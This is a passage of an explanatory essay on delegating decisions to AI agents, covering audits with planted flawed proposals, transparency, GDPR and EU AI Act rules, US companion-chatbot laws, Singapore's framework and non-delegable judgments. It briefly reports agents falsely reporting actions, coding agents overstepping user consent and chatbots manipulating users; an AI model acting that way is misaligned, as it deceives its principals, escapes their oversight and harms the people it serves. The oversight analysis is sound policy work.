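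Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which such decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure that those people use their own judgment, and every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway. To test whether people use their own judgment, they suggest planting flawed proposals and reporting how many the responsible people reject, because approval can be a formality. Other fields already use similar tests. US airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know.

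This is a good measure of whether reviewers catch errors, but it has two weaknesses for decisions at this level. A company makes few such decisions, so reviewers would notice if it planted many fakes. Even if they rejected 20 out of 20 flawed proposals, they could still be missing as many as 14% of flaws. Planted flaws also don't measure the agent's influence over choices where every option is defensible, such as which of two promising lines of research to fund. To measure that, a company could randomly assign which option the agent recommends, as the trial with analysts did, and record how often the final decision matches the recommendation.

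The third disclosure depends on the company noticing that an AI crossed the line and admitting it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want outsiders to check the reports. They point out that the published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far, of Anthropic, left out most of the decisive evidence, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary access is enough. They propose that a US government center, CAISSI, write a common standard, and that companies report either to the government or in the safety reports that laws such as California's already require.

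### What transparency should include

"Transparency" covers several kinds of information that serve different people. Dykstra points out that no single explanation suits everyone, since an operator needs to know how to stop a system now, while an auditor needs to know what evidence supports the claims about it. Transparency for delegation has five parts worth separating.

| What is disclosed | Who needs it most |
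|---|---|
| That an AI is deciding | Anyone dealing with the agent or subject to its decision |
| What its limits are | The principal, and anyone making a deal with the agent |
| Whose interests it serves | The principal, before she takes its advice |
| Why it decided as it did | The person affected, who may want to challenge it |
| What it did | The principal, and whoever investigates a failure |

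Telling people they are dealing with an AI is the easiest part to require, but it did not reduce persuasion in the experiment with political chatbots, where nearly everyone already knew. Disclosure is more useful to someone who would otherwise not know, such as a rejected loan applicant, because she can't ask for human review if she doesn't know the decision was automated.

Limits matter to outsiders as well as to the principal. A hotel that takes a nonrefundable booking from Marta's assistant would like to know whether she allowed it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a payment protocol, AP2, in which the principal signs a digital mandate specifying what the agent may spend, so a seller can check the agent's authority without trusting its word. The evidence that stating limits helps comes mainly from tests on agents. For example, coding agents overstepped less when their prompt explicitly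 stated what the user had consented to. Researchers have largely not tested whether telling people an agent's limits improves their decisions. Yan suggests showing people examples, which would probably help more than an abstract list.

Disclosing whose interests an agent serves has the best experimental support, provided that people see the agent's actual instructions. Showing people the instructions halved the political chatbot's effect on opinions, while a "Sponsored" label and a warning did much less in the shopping experiment.

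Explanations are riskier because they can also persuade, as the agent's reasoning may have done in the study of resuscitation decisions. The case for giving reasons is stronger after a decision than before it, because a person who has already lost something through the decision has a motive to look for mistakes in the explanation and can take it to someone who can overturn the decision.

Marta needs a record of the agent's actions to catch mistakes, but the agent shouldn't write it, since agents sometimes report actions they have not taken. A log from the mail service or the bank avoids this problem. Such a log can expose private information, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party confirm what happened without passing on the underlying data. No experiment described so far has tested how many errors principals find by reading logs, although researchers could easily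 test this by planting errors.

### Automated decisions under European data law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* says such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law permits them. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

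Having an employee sign off on each decision does not necessarily exempt a company from the rule. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a related argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which said that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided who got a loan. According to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), producing a score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if the agency's clients give the score a determining role in granting credit. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* gives the test as whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

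The ruling gives real authority more weight than formal authority, which the evidence on advice supports. It doesn't specify how strongly staff can rely on a score before the rule applies. Suppose a bank's decisions match the score in 98 cases out of 100. Its staff might be copying the score, or they might be examining each case and agreeing with an accurate score. The bank could tell these apart by giving staff some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they correct. Courts will have to decide in later cases how far the same reasoning extends to an AI agent that drafts a decision inside a single organization, but it would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by building its own scoring system instead of buying one.

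A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that she was entitled to a description of the procedure Dun & Bradstreet actually applied, including which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result would be one suitable explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet regards part of the information as a trade secret, it must give that part to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

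The suggestion about different data suits language models well. A model's explanation of why it refused someone may be fluent but wrong. Instead of relying on it, a company can run the same application again with a higher income or without a missed payment and report what changes. It should repeat each test many times, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

These rights protect the phone customer more than Marta. She chose to delegate, and most of her assistant's decisions, such as picking a hotel, have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone. The rights would matter if she used an AI to turn down job applicants.

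### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied in stages since February 2025. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of the remaining stages, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* with the original start date of the Act's bans.

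| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | February 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content (Article 50) | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material (Article 5) | December 2, 2026 |
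| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | December 2, 2027 |
| The same, for AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies when the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

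The first ban applies if the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone planned the harm. This suits AI systems, which may become manipulative through training that nobody designed for that purpose. But the requirement of significant harm excludes much of what experiments have measured. An assistant that guilt-trips Marta into booking a hotel that costs $150 too much has manipulated her, but probably hasn't caused significant harm under the Act. Without this threshold, the Act's heaviest fines could apply to ordinary advertising, but with it, the Act can't be Marta's main protection. Consumer law would be a more promising basis for a complaint, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring such serious damage.

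Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits, so a travel assistant would normally fall outside the rule. Under the Article, overseers should also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not be enough, because nothing in the experiments suggests that people who know about this tendency stop having it. Regulators would learn more by asking companies how many planted errors their overseers catch.

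The amendment also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding. The change spares small firms some paperwork, but an overseer who doesn't understand a high-risk system can't provide the oversight that Article 14 calls for.

Article 50 contains four duties, and Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* notes that one system can trigger several. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, they cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, systems that recognize emotions or sort people biometrically, and deepfakes and some published text. The grace period until December applied only to marking synthetic content. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI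 kept its August date.

That duty sensibly exempts cases where the fact is already obvious. The more serious gap is that Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to reveal its instructions or who pays for its recommendations. The AI Act requires the disclosure that made no difference in the chatbot experiment, but not the one that halved persuasion. The duty on emotion recognition could matter to a principal whose assistant watches for moments of weakness, but the Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data. The duty would therefore cover an assistant that detected sadness in Marta's voice, but not one that inferred it from what she typed.

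### State laws on companion chatbots and Singapore's framework

US states have concentrated on companion apps. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

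California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without waiting for a regulator to act.

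The suicide procedures address a grave danger that disclosure would not fix, but the reminders look less useful. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, attachment grew out of conversations of five to ten minutes a day, too short to trigger a three-hour reminder. The manipulative goodbyes worked after only five minutes, on people who knew the companion was an AI. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted features that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that restriction. Neither law directly regulates what a companion may say when a user tries to leave.

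In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organizations assess the risks and limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and help users take responsibility for their part. The framework calls for human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and for checks that this approval remains effective. It also recommends telling users what an agent can do and what data it can access, and watching for the loss of basic skills.

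The framework comes closer to Marta's record of limits than anything in the AI Act or the state laws, and it addresses the problems of empty approval and lost skill. But it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law unless another rule covers the same conduct. The American laws are enforceable but narrow, so an app maker can comply and still design the app's goodbye messages to keep people talking.

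### Decisions that should not be delegated at all

All these rules assume that delegation is acceptable under the right conditions. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should keep making evaluative judgments, such as whether a traveler is suspicious or a job applicant is good, however well a machine seems to perform. Doctors can eventually find out whether a scan shows a tumor, but no comparable fact would show whether a machine was right to call someone suspicious, so nobody can establish that the machine works. Delegating such judgments would also let machines shape the standards people have to live up to, and settling those standards is part of how a society governs itself.

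Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people may never choose to let fully autonomous agents make moral decisions, because current agents are poor at them. Better agents could remove that objection but not Robbins's, because even a machine that always agreed with expert judges would still apply standards that nobody could verify. It could also keep applying them after people's views had changed.

The usual reply is that human judgment is also unreliable. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, mostly warn about automation, but they note ample evidence of bias and noise in human decisions, where noise means deciding similar cases differently for no good reason. An organization that doesn't measure these problems can't know how good its human decisions are. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms could improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail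 decisions, and adds that once someone has found a fault, it can be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. The principle of keeping a decision in human hands does harm if it means that more people go to jail for no good reason.

The reply is strong against anyone who treats human decisions as a safe default, but weaker as an argument for delegating evaluation itself. The bail research concerns predictions that courts can later check, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Better predictions don't settle how much risk justifies locking up someone who has not been convicted. A legislature could set the acceptable risk openly and let an algorithm estimate who exceeds it, but someone would still have to decide what to predict. Police records list arrests rather than crimes, and an algorithm trained on them may reproduce the bias it was meant to remove.

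Consistency also does harm when the standard is wrong. A biased loan officer harms the applicants who come to that desk, but they can try another bank. If every bank uses the same model, an applicant may get the same refusal everywhere. Robodebt applied the same faulty method to hundreds of thousands of people.

Robbins's argument also applies less well to decisions about a person's own life. Whether to attempt resuscitation is a highly evaluative decision, but an agent's answer can be checked against what the patient would have chosen. An agent that matched a patient's considered wishes better than her relatives could would be serving her values, and she might reasonably authorize it in advance. The same is true of Marta if she lets an assistant choose restaurants by her taste. Nobody can give that authorization for everyone who applies for a job or passes through an airport, so the case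 for reserving evaluative decisions for humans is strongest when an institution exercises power over people who had no part in the delegation.

Reserving a decision for a person is worthwhile only if the person can actually make it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", where someone with no meaningful control is kept in the process to take the blame. An official who has 30 seconds to confirm that a traveler is suspicious, with the system's assessment already on the screen, adds little judgment. In such cases the institution would have to give the official enough time, the underlying evidence and the power to say no, or stop making the decision at that scale.
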